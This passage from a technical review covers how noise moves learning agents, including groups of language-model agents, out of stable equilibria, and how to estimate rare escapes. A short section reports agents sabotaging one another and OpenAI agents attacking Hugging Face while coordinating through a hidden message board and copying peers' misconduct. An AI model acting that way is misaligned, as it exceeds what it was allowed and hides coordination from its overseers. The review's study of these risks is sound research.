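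A calculation with the payoffs above shows one way this could happen. Two agents that always defect still cooperate by accident 5% of the time. Against such a partner, cooperating earns −0.14 on average and defecting earns 0.075, a difference of 0.215. About once in 160,000 rounds, both agents cooperate by accident twice in a row. Each then receives 1 for cooperating after mutual cooperation, where its estimate was −0.14. If its batch contains no other example of that choice, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the estimate by 0.34, which is enough to make cooperating look better than defecting. Both agents have then switched from always-defect to grim trigger, and ordinary learning changes their strategies further from there. The calculation ignores noise in the agents' other estimates, but 160,000 rounds is of the same order of magnitude as the learning times in the simulations.

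Win-stay, lose-shift is better protected against such accidents because mistakes regularly lead its players into all four situations. A batch of 2,048 rounds therefore contains at least about five examples of each action in each situation. Under always-defect, a batch contains on average only 0.26 examples of cooperating after mutual cooperation. The estimates that keep agents playing always-defect are therefore the noisiest, much as error rates differ between equilibria in the models of Bergin and Lipman.

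These figures also make it unclear how much of the gain comes from noise. About 77% of the batches under always-defect contain no example of cooperating after mutual cooperation, so the agent has no data to update its estimate for that case. A finite batch therefore changes the average learning step as well as the noise, as in the corrected averaged model of Q-learning, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

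The batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to learn to cooperate, and learners that updated after every round needed about a million. Very low exploration made learning slow, but too much exploration prevents win-stay, lose-shift from being an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, it is an equilibrium at an exploration rate of 0.1 if the discount factor exceeds 0.60. At a rate of 0.3 the discount factor must exceed 0.93, and above a rate of about 0.33 no discount factor is high enough. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that an early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation because its runs were too short and its agents explored too little. They also point out that regulators should consider how quickly pricing algorithms learn to collude, since collusion that takes too long to learn may never occur in a real market.

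### Quasi-cycles

Noise can also change behaviour without moving agents to another equilibrium. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied two rock-paper-scissors players who use the same softmax learning rule as Realpe-Gomez and colleagues' agents and forget a fraction λ of their scores at each update. If they forget fast enough, the averaged model spirals into the equal mixture of the three actions and stays there, but the simulated players keep circling it fairly regularly.

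Near the equal mixture, each update without noise multiplies a deviation by the complex number

$$1-\lambda\pm\frac{i\,\Gamma}{\sqrt3},$$

where Γ is the sensitivity of the softmax rule. Multiplying by a complex number both turns the deviation and changes its size. For Γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, which are among Galla's settings, each update turns it by 3.3 degrees and shrinks it by 0.8%. A full turn takes 108 updates, and 41% of the deviation is still left at the end of it.

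Sampling noise adds a new small deviation at every update, before the old ones have died out. If ρ is the factor by which a deviation shrinks (0.9917 in this case) and s² is the variance that each update adds, the total variance settles at

$$\frac{s^2}{1-\rho^2}\approx 60\,s^2.$$

The swings are therefore nearly eight times as large as the noise from one update. With batches of ten rounds, each batch shifts the probability of playing rock by about 0.9 percentage points, but the accumulated swings have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The swings have a regular rhythm because all the deviations rotate at the same speed.

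The swings grow as the equilibrium becomes less stable. With λ = 0.003, the multiplier is 19 instead of 8, although the averaged model still predicts that the players settle down. Bladon and colleagues reach the same conclusion for finite populations, where the size of a quasi-cycle depends mainly on how slowly the most persistent disturbance decays.

*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) reports quasi-cycles between cooperation and defection. Two players choose among always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, with the payoffs that Bladon and colleagues used. Forgetting has much the same effect as mutation in the evolutionary model. When forgetting is moderate, the averaged model can spiral into a mixture with substantial cooperation. With batches of ten, the simulated players instead swing between cooperating more and defecting more throughout the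 run. The average over 100 runs matches the averaged model because the runs are at different points in their cycles and the swings cancel. A plot of only that average would make the players appear to have settled down.

Learning rules that converge in theory have the same problem. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) examines the lagging anchor, a rule that draws each player back towards its own recent strategy so that learning converges. When players have to estimate each other's strategies from samples, quasi-cycles appear in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) reports quasi-cycles in games with more than two players.

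Larger batches make a quasi-cycle smaller, whereas the oscillations of Goll's Q-learners would continue without noise. A large swing may cross the edge of the basin of attraction if that edge is close.

### Noise that accumulates

Forgetting keeps these swings bounded. Players who never forget accumulate noise without limit, and Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos work out the consequences in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*. They study follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of rules in which each player adds up what every action would have earned and then chooses a mixed strategy. The strategy maximises the expected score minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. With the most common penalty, based on entropy, the noise-free version is the replicator equation. They add random shocks to the scores:

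$$dY=v\,dt+\sigma\,dW,$$

where Y is the vector of scores, v the true payoffs and σ the size of the shocks, which may depend on the current strategies.

If two actions always have the same expected payoff, a player without noise who starts at 50–50 stays there, but if each score receives independent shocks with σ = 1, the difference between the scores follows a random walk with no drift back toward zero. The player first puts 90% of its probability on one action after 2.4 units of time on average. After 100 units, the chance that it puts at least 90% on one of the two actions is 88%.

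Cauvin and colleagues prove that in every finite game, with probability one, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and does so again and again. The theorem assumes that the shocks never vanish, that no two scores receive exactly the same shocks, and that the penalty meets a mild technical condition, which the standard choices do. The bound on the mean waiting time is very loose. For the entropy penalty and two actions, its exponent grows as 1/δ², where δ is the allowed distance from a pure strategy.

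If the penalty is also bounded, play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has none, so play in that game never converges. Noise-free players circle the mixed equilibrium at a constant distance, while noisy players tend to move outwards and switch between nearly pure strategies.

The equilibria that attract play are exactly the strict ones, in which any player who deviates alone does worse. In the Stag Hunt, both all-stag and all-hare are strict, and play may never escape from either. Suppose a player's score for stag is 5 higher than its score for hare, so it hunts stag 99.3% of the time. If its partner keeps hunting stag, the lead grows by about 1 per unit of time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. With σ = 1, the probability that the lead ever falls to zero is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the lead reaches 15, the probability is 3 in 10 million.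 A Q-learner with a constant learning rate gives old rewards less and less weight, so its lead stops growing and its risk of escape does not fall.

The results depend on where noise enters the model. Cauvin and colleagues compare their model with another noisy version of the replicator equation, in which agents imitate one another. In the imitation model, enough noise makes every pure strategy stable in every game, even cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Like the usual averaged models of Q-learning, Cauvin and colleagues' own model assumes that a player always receives information about all its actions, so it leaves out the slow updating of rarely chosen actions.

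### Agents with neural networks

Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested how far such theories describe agents that use neural networks. They trained independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent's network estimates the value of its actions and learns from randomly selected stored experiences. They used four two-player games (the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies, the Stag Hunt and Chicken) and Simple Spread, in which three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. On the two-player games, they also ran ordinary Q-learning and a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

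With small learning rates, Q-learning and the policy-gradient method stayed close to the replicator equation. Under Boltzmann exploration, the deep Q-networks mostly did too, and they usually ended near mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in matching pennies their cycles grew wider, and from some starting points their final behaviour did not match the equation's prediction.

Under ε-greedy exploration, the networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in one of two separate states, although the game has a single equilibrium. This could mean the algorithm has two attractors. But the states are regions of the networks' parameter space, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues do not show that one corresponds to cooperation and the other to defection. They also do not report how often noise moves a pair of networks from one state to the other.

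The long-run behaviour was classified using three measures, computed from eight training runs per game. The spread is the overall size of the variances and covariances of the agents' parameters. The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which nearby paths separate. It is negative near a fixed point, close to zero for a cycle and positive for chaos. The correlation dimension is 0 for a point, 1 for a closed loop and usually a non-integer above 1 for a chaotic attractor.

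| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

The measures do not support all of the conclusions drawn from them. The text treats the dimension in the Prisoner's Dilemma as approximately zero and infers a fixed point, but the value is 0.438, with a 95% interval of ±0.042. In Simple Spread, the text treats an almost identical value, 0.441, as evidence of a quasi-cycle. A Lyapunov exponent near zero also suggests a cycle or neutral stability rather than a fixed point. Noise makes the dimension even harder to interpret, because points scattered at random around a fixed point in a plane have a dimension of about two at small scales.

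The Stag Hunt results also need care because the game does not test whether noise leads agents to a safer but lower-paying equilibrium. In the payoff table, a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets 0 instead of 3, so stag is the better choice once 43% of partners hunt it. This makes stag both the payoff-dominant and the risk-dominant equilibrium.

With only eight runs per game, an unusual end state that occurred 5% of the time would have a 66% chance of never appearing.

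### Gradient noise

In the simplest models of errors, every agent makes mistakes at a fixed rate. A neural network has an additional source of noise, because each training step estimates the slope of the loss (the measure of the network's error) from a few examples. The size of this gradient noise depends on the network's current parameters. If the network fits every training example perfectly, every example gives a slope of zero and the noise disappears. When it fits some examples badly, the estimated slope depends heavily on which examples the step uses.

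Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) prove in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that with step size η, the long-run probability that training is near a valley of the loss is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/\eta}$, where E is the valley's energy. As in the theory of stochastic stability, E comes from the minimum-weight tree of transitions that leads to the valley. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, E is twice the loss divided by σ², so the lowest valley is the most likely.

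If the noise varies between valleys, training can be more likely to be found in a higher valley than in a lower one. Suppose one valley is 2 units below the barrier and has a noise variance of 4, while the next is 1 unit below and has a variance of 1. The effective barrier to leaving a valley is twice its depth divided by its noise variance, which gives 2 × 2/4 = 1 for the deeper valley and 2 × 1/1 = 2 for the shallower one. At a step size of 0.1, training stays about 22,000 times as long in the shallower valley.

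Azizian and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise variance rose in proportion to the loss. In one dimension, the cost of an escape is then

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\ln\frac{f_{\text{barrier}}}{f_{\text{valley}}},$$

where f is the loss and the noise variance is σ²f. Take a barrier at a loss of 1, valleys at 0.1 and 0.01, σ² = 1 and a step size of 0.2. With constant noise, training stays about 2.5 times as long in the lower valley as in the higher one. With noise proportional to the loss, it stays about ten billion times as long. This protection is probably weaker in multi-agent reinforcement learning, because a partner's random actions keep rewards unpredictable and the loss above zero.

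In both examples, the exit time still follows the exponential law that Azizian and colleagues proved for training. The growth is slower than exponential only if the loss has no valleys other than the lowest. Both of their papers assume that very large errors in the estimated slope are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution.

Heavy-tailed noise violates this assumption. Suppose the probability of an error larger than z is about $z^{-a}$. An update moves the parameters by η times the error, so crossing a distance D in a single jump requires an error larger than D/η. The mean wait for one is

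$$\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^a$$

updates. For a = 2, cutting the step size tenfold makes the wait 100 times as long. Under the exponential law, it would raise the exponential factor to the tenth power. The height of the barrier hardly matters for such a jump, because the system does not have to climb it gradually.

Researchers disagree about whether heavy tails matter in training. Several groups have proved that, under general conditions, the parameters themselves have a heavy-tailed long-run distribution. Azizian and colleagues reply that these results describe only how often the parameters become extremely large, not which valleys training visits. They also point out that the noise is bounded, and so meets their assumption, when the data set is finite and the loss has a bounded slope.

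Both positions can be right, because heavy-tailed parameters do not require heavy-tailed noise. Suppose that each update either doubles a parameter, with probability 1/3, or halves it, with probability 2/3, and then adds a small constant. The random factor never exceeds 2, and the parameter usually shrinks. Yet a run of doublings can make it very large, and in the long run the probability that it exceeds x falls only roughly as 1/x. Such growth takes many updates, whereas the power law for exit times follows from single large jumps, which bounded noise rules out once the step size is small enough.

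The question is still open for groups of learning agents. The theorems assume a fixed loss and independent samples, but each agent's loss changes as its partners learn, and agents reuse stored experiences for many updates. Rewards can also have heavy tails. Barfuss and Meylahn cite a study in which external noise of this kind increased cooperation among reinforcement learners.

Measured exit times can distinguish the two laws only if they cover a wide enough range of step sizes. If halving the step size makes the exit time four times as long, either law could explain the result. Halving the step size again would multiply the exit time by four under the power law and by 16 under the exponential one.

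### Exploration as a stabilizer

Exploration adds noise, but its average effect can make learning more stable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study actor–critic learners, which keep separate records of their action probabilities (the actor) and their value estimates (the critic). Each agent receives a bonus, with weight η, for keeping its choices varied. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, the averaged model is

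$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D(z)-\eta z.$$

Here z is the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, and D is the difference between their values. The last term weakens every preference at a constant rate, much like the forgetting in Galla's models, so a preference lasts only if the preferred action keeps earning more than the other.

Without exploration, an equilibrium in which agents mix all their actions cannot attract nearby paths. Exploration makes such an equilibrium stable if the exploration parameter η exceeds the rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow. Geng and colleagues demonstrate this in a version of matching pennies with two alternating situations. At a discount factor of 0.95 and without exploration, starting points that differed by 0.001 led to very different paths. With η = 0.1, all ten random starting points led to the 50–50 mixture.

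Exploration can also remove an undesirable attractor. In a second game, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 5. Any defection degrades the environment, and both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 rounds on average. At a discount factor of 0.9 and η = 0.5, only about half of the starting points lead to the cooperative equilibrium. Solving the equilibrium condition gives a second stable state in which agents cooperate about 13% of the time. At η = 1.5 that state no longer exists, and every starting point with some chance of each action leads to almost complete cooperation. A population that noise had pushed into defection would therefore recover. At η = 5.5, however, agents explore so much that the only equilibrium has about 51% cooperation.

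These results come from an averaged model, so they show how exploration changes the drift but not how sampling noise affects it. Geng and colleagues compared the model with simulated agents only for η = 0. In those simulations, the actor's learning rate was 100,000 times smaller than the critic's, and agents that learn faster could behave differently.

The form of exploration also affects whether learning settles. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on matching pennies, learning settled at a fixed point if ε-greedy exploration fell to zero by the end of training, but cycled if a little exploration remained. An ε-greedy agent takes random actions without weakening its preferences, so it lacks the restoring term that stabilizes the actor–critic learners.

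## Sudden shifts in groups of language-model agents

Reinforcement learners adapt by changing stored estimates or the weights of a network. Agents built on a large language model usually keep their weights fixed while they interact, and adapt through prompts that contain a record of recent events. Once an event drops out of that record, it no longer affects the agent directly. The model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities, which makes the agent's behaviour noisy. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is, as in Boltzmann exploration.

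A short memory makes such agents easy to model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, study a game with two words, in which an agent that remembers up to three interactions has only 85 possible memories. They measure how likely the language model is to choose each word given each memory, and then simulate thousands of agents from the stored probabilities without generating any text. The same probabilities give an averaged model:

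$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_{i,j}x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory k, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. Because the probabilities come from the language model, this equation avoids the kind of error found in the usual averaged models of Q-learning. Flint and colleagues compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 generated answers for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences.

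The simulations also assume that agents choose independently, given their memories, but copies of one model may not. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. This shows a shared tendency but not necessarily shared noise, since 30 independent agents that each chose the name 60% of the time would give about the same result. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time, which suggests that something in their common situation triggered the defection. If errors coincide like this, a large group can shift as easily as a small group of independent agents.

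### How a convention forms

The best-studied experiment is the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a letter. According to the prompt, a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The prompt also listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. Groups usually had 24 agents and a choice of ten letters. Each group ran on one of four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

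With all four models, the agents reached a shared convention. This took about 15 population rounds for every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Each population round has as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even where individual agents had no initial preference. The bias came from how agents responded to mixed experience. Suppose a Llama 3.1 agent plays M while its partner plays Q, then plays Q while its partner plays M. It chooses M next 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, this asymmetry favours M, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention, over Q, the weak one.

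### Planted agents and noise

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and introduced committed agents that always used the other. The smallest committed group that overturned the convention ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which convention was in place.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured these thresholds for every pair among eight words for emotions. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% moved the convention from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. Going through a third word sometimes took fewer committed agents in total than the direct route, but this was true of fewer than 10% of such detours.

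Committed agents push in the same direction at every interaction, which changes the average drift. The shifts they cause are therefore not escapes, and an averaged model with an extra term for committed agents reproduces the thresholds in large groups. In small groups, the threshold can vary substantially from run to run because part of the push can come from chance.

A minority too small to overturn a convention by itself can still make random errors much more likely to overturn it. In the Stag Hunt with 20 agents who play in rounds, errors alone end all-stag play after about 3,000 rounds on average. If one planted agent always hunts hare, five errors among the other 19 are enough, and the average falls to about 500 rounds. With three planted agents, it falls to 20 rounds. Six planted agents end all-stag play without any errors.

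Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weak letter switched to the strong one without any committed agents. They may have switched because the weak convention was unstable, rather than because noise pushed them out of a stable one. Flint and colleagues' 2025 stability analysis covers the same model with 11 pairs of words, and for nine of them at least one of the two consensus states is unstable. Even a large group leaves an unstable state quickly. In *Indirect tipping*, DeepSeek groups also moved from "trust" to "anticipation" without committed agents, even in the averaged model, which has no sampling noise.

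### How group size affects consensus

Larger groups make the outcome of the naming game more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. Flint and colleagues found that the group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In small groups, early chance events can decide the convention before the average drift has much effect.

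This result covers which consensus a group reaches but not how long it stays there. In 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, the published stability values are negative for both consensus states, so both are stable. In these cases, a small group could settle on the weaker word and later escape to the stronger one. The simulations cannot show this escape because each run stops once the group agrees.

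*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that the number of interactions a group needs to reach agreement grows roughly as $N^{1.3}$ to $N^{1.4}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. Going from three agents to 24 therefore multiplies the total by 14 to 19, which is about twice as many interactions per agent. Escapes from a stable consensus, however, should become exponentially rarer as a group grows, so the time a group takes to reach a consensus is a poor predictor of how long that consensus will last.

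That exponential law assumes that agents respond in the same way whatever the size of the group. They may not if each agent sees everyone's opinion. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses an experiment of this kind by De Marzo, Castellano and García. Let m be the lead of one opinion over the other, from −1 to 1. An agent adopts the first opinion with probability

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\,[1+\tanh(\beta m)],$$

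where β measures how strongly the majority attracts it. The averaged model has a stable consensus only if β exceeds 1. But β can fall as the group grows, because a small majority is harder to detect in a long list of opinions. De Marzo and his co-authors found that consensus failed above about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B, while more capable models still reached it in groups of about 1,000.

A larger group can therefore be less stable. If agents revise independently, one at a time, adding up the log ratios of backward to forward steps gives an escape cost per agent of

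$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-m_*^2)-\tfrac12\beta m_*^2,$$

where $m_*$ is the lead at the stable consensus. The cost is 0.33 at β = 2 and 0.024 at β = 1.2. Suppose, for illustration, that β falls from 2 to 1.2 as a group grows from 50 agents to 200. The exponent of the exit time then falls from 16 to 5, and the exponential factor from about 12 million to about 120.

Agents may also favour one answer from the start. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) fits a similar response curve to measurements of single agents, with an added preference that depends on the claim under discussion. Such a preference makes one consensus harder to leave than the other.

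### Groups that lose their consensus

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, come closest to measuring exits. In their naming game, ten agents chose among ten invented labels for 200 rounds, with no committed agents. They compared two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, in 72 matched runs each:

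| Number of runs in which the group | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| reached full agreement | 72 | 72 |
| later lost it | 72 | 3 |
| agreed in the final round | 31 | 72 |
| agreed throughout the last 20 rounds | 0 | 72 |

The difference seems to come from how the models treat recent evidence. Saab and Abdallah gave each model a history containing four records of one label and one newer record of another. The smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, ranked the newer label first in 69% of these tests, and the larger model did so in 2.7%. So when an agent in a group using the smaller model happens to choose a different label, its partner is likely to copy it. A longer memory did not help these groups agree. With randomly chosen partners, they ended in agreement in five of nine runs when agents remembered three interactions, and in one of nine when they remembered ten.

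Sensitivity to order, however, does not explain everything. Saab and Abdallah placed a conflicting record at the end of the agents' histories after a group had agreed. Groups of both sizes lost their convention in all 18 runs, but all later recovered.

These counts are not exit times, because full agreement ends as soon as one agent chooses a different label, whereas an exit requires the group to cross the edge of a basin of attraction. The three groups using the 32-billion-parameter model that lost agreement had regained it by the end, which is consistent with an ordinary fluctuation. Groups using the 14-billion-parameter model lost agreement so regularly that full agreement may not be an attractor for that model.

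Noise-driven escape occurs within a single language model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows the early model GPT-2 falling into loops of repeated text at a low temperature and later leaving them. These loops are metastable, but they involve no interaction between agents.

### Collapse in shared-resource simulations

Experiments on cooperation usually give the agents a resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. In the best-known example, GovSim (2024), language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or the costs of pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises the GovSim results by saying that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

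Newer models still fail often. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery with five agents and 12 rounds. In half of the runs, the agents could also propose laws as short programs and vote on them. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Each percentage below comes from 40 runs, five per model:

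| Fishery | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is uncertain, since its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the last two rows, the lake's capacity falls during the run, so supply shrinks whether or not the agents make mistakes. With too few fish, the group could still survive by removing a member or using savings. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but when the preview named that member, only 1.6% of these proposals passed across all three fisheries. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised success in the scarcest fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%, and so did letting the agents reason for longer.

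The fishery with enough for everyone has a tipping point. The remaining fish double each round, up to 100, and the five agents together need 35. If they catch exactly 35 from a stock of S, the next stock is 2(S − 35), which is smaller than S whenever S is below 70. Two different histories can therefore empty the lake:

| Catch | Stock at the start of each round |
|---|---|
| 70 once, then 35 each round | 100, 60, 50, 30, 0 |
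| 55 every round | 100, 90, 70, 30, 0 |

In the first case, a single bad round pushes the stock out of its basin, and even a modest catch then makes it collapse unless the agents cut back and live on savings. In the second case, the agents overfish from the start. Survival rates cannot distinguish the escape in the first case from the steady decline in the second, but the catches in each round could.

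Five runs per model are also too few to detect rare collapses. Pooling the runs doesn't solve this, because a success rate of 52.5% across all eight models could mean that some models nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of steady decline. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 drew on a shared energy reserve and could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill over the first 12 rounds, depending on the model. The average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7.

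A calculation of the best joint plan shows that the agents could have sustained the reserve by reducing their demand. But they asked for too much from the beginning, so an averaged model based on their typical requests would predict the decline. An averaged model would probably also predict what happened in an experiment where Anthropic's agents shared a job queue. They checked the queue up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

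Defection cascades that follow neutral drift require a long period of stable cooperation. None of these experiments establishes such a period and then records how it ends, so they cannot test for these cascades.

### What has happened in deployed systems

Outside simulations, the evidence is mostly individual incidents. *Indirect tipping* cites studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents form communities around shared narratives. Anthropic based one simulation on behaviour it had seen in deployment. Three agents, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, began to sabotage one another. Anthropic's figures on how these conflicts ended come from the simulation.

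Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson warns that misbehaviour could spread through a large group and produce a "sudden turn", but adds that it is unclear how strongly it spreads, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

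Real groups of agents have coordinated, copied one another's misconduct and come into conflict. The cases described above in which committed minorities reversed conventions, groups repeatedly lost consensus and resources collapsed all come from simulations. No public report shows that noise moved a deployed group out of a long-lasting stable state.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured exit times for groups of language-model agents. The naming game would be a good place to start. A researcher could choose two words for which the averaged model has two stable consensus states, fill every agent's memory with the weaker word and include no committed agents. Each run would continue until the group had moved into the other word's basin, so that a single stray choice would not count as an exit. Repeating this with 6, 12, 24 and 48 agents would show whether the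 logarithm of the mean exit time grows in proportion to group size and, if so, how much each additional agent adds to it.

Stored probabilities allow long runs with little computation, but the simulation must keep very small values. At a temperature of 0.5, a difference of 10 between the model's raw scores for two words gives the less likely one a probability of about 2 in a billion. If the program rounds this to zero, a group in full agreement can never leave that state. Even without rounding, an escape that needed six such errors at about the same time would be too rare to observe, so the experiment needs words or temperatures that make errors more common. The researcher would also have to repeat the experiment with live models whose prompts partly overlap, because drawing each agent's choice separately from stored probabilities leaves out errors that several agents make together.

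## Estimating how often rare escapes happen

Suppose a developer tests a group of agents in 3,000 independent runs and sees no escape. If the true probability of an escape is p per run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out only probabilities above about one in 1,000. In general, the upper bound after n runs without an escape is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If customers then use the group a million times, there could still be about 1,000 escapes. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without an escape.

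The bound applies only when a group learns for as long as the test runs lasted. If each run lasted 10,000 updates and the escape rate was constant, the test covered 30 million updates and bounds the rate at about one escape per 10 million updates. In a deployment where each group learns for a million updates, nearly 10% of groups could still escape.

Estimating a probability takes more runs than bounding it, because the estimate has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ after k escapes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say that an event with probability 10⁻⁵ requires about a million samples. That many samples contain ten occurrences on average, so the relative error is about 32%.

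### What to report from repeated runs

Researchers usually train with several random seeds and plot the average learning curve. Averaging hides escapes even when many runs contain one. Suppose every group cooperates 95% of the time until it suddenly drops to 5%, and the mean exit time is 10,000 updates. Since the drops come at different times, the average curve declines smoothly. After 5,000 updates it stands at about 60%, although every group is cooperating either 95% or 5% of the time.

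A more useful report gives the number of runs that left the basin, when each one left, and the total time all runs spent inside it. For example, if 100 runs last up to 10,000 updates each and three leave, after 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 updates, the runs spend a total of 985,000 updates in the basin. Dividing by the three exits gives an estimated mean exit time of about 330,000 updates. With so few exits, the 95% interval is wide, from about 110,000 to 1.6 million updates. The average of the three observed times, 5,000, would be far too low because it ignores the 97 runs that stayed.

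### Multilevel splitting

Splitting makes rare escapes cheaper to study by building them up from partial ones:

1. Choose a measure of progress towards the escape, and several stages along it.
2. Start many trajectories near the attractor. Run each until it reaches the first stage or falls back, and record the share that reaches it.
3. Copy the successful trajectories to restore the original number, and continue each copy with fresh random numbers.
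4. Repeat this for each later stage, until some trajectories leave the basin.
5. Multiply the recorded shares.

If one in ten trajectories passes each stage, the probability of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 trajectories per stage, the relative error would be about 21% if the stages were independent. This takes 5,000 partial runs, while plain testing would need about 2.2 million complete runs for the same precision.

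The Stag Hunt with 20 agents who revise one at a time has a known answer, so it can be used to check an estimate. An escape attempt begins when one agent tries hare. It fails if all agents return to stag and succeeds if six agents hunt hare.

| Stage | Probability of reaching it before everybody returns to stag |
|---|---|
| From 1 hare hunter to 2 | 0.50 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.49 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.37 |
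| From 4 to 5 | 0.25 |
| From 5 to 6 | 0.17 |

The product is about one in 258. A new attempt begins every 55.5 revisions on average, so the mean exit time is 258 × 55.5, or about 14,300 revisions, which matches the exact calculation. With 100 agents, the method needs about twenty stages to go from the usual five hare hunters to 26, but it avoids simulating 21 billion revisions per agent.

*Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009) reviews a version of splitting that calculates transition rates from a series of stages. The method also works for random systems out of equilibrium, which matters for learning agents because their average drift often cannot be represented as motion on an energy landscape.

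The stages can also be set during the simulation. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) run a set of trajectories until each one returns to the start or escapes. They then repeatedly discard the trajectory that made the least progress and replace it with a copy of one that got further. The copy follows the original until it passes the furthest point the discarded trajectory reached, then continues at random. With 100 trajectories, each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by 0.99, so reaching one in 100,000 takes about 1,150 replacements. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any number of trajectories and any measure of progress.

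If several trajectories tie for the lowest maximum, the proof requires the algorithm to discard all of them. In one test, a version that discarded only one at a time gave a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² when the correct value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ties are common in groups of agents because progress is often measured by counting the agents who have switched. The copies must also include everything that affects future learning, such as value estimates, network weights, stored experiences and the state of the environment.

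### Importance sampling

Another approach is to simulate an altered system in which escapes are common and then correct for the alteration. If trajectory y has probability p(y) in the real system and q(y) in the altered one, the estimate from n simulated trajectories is

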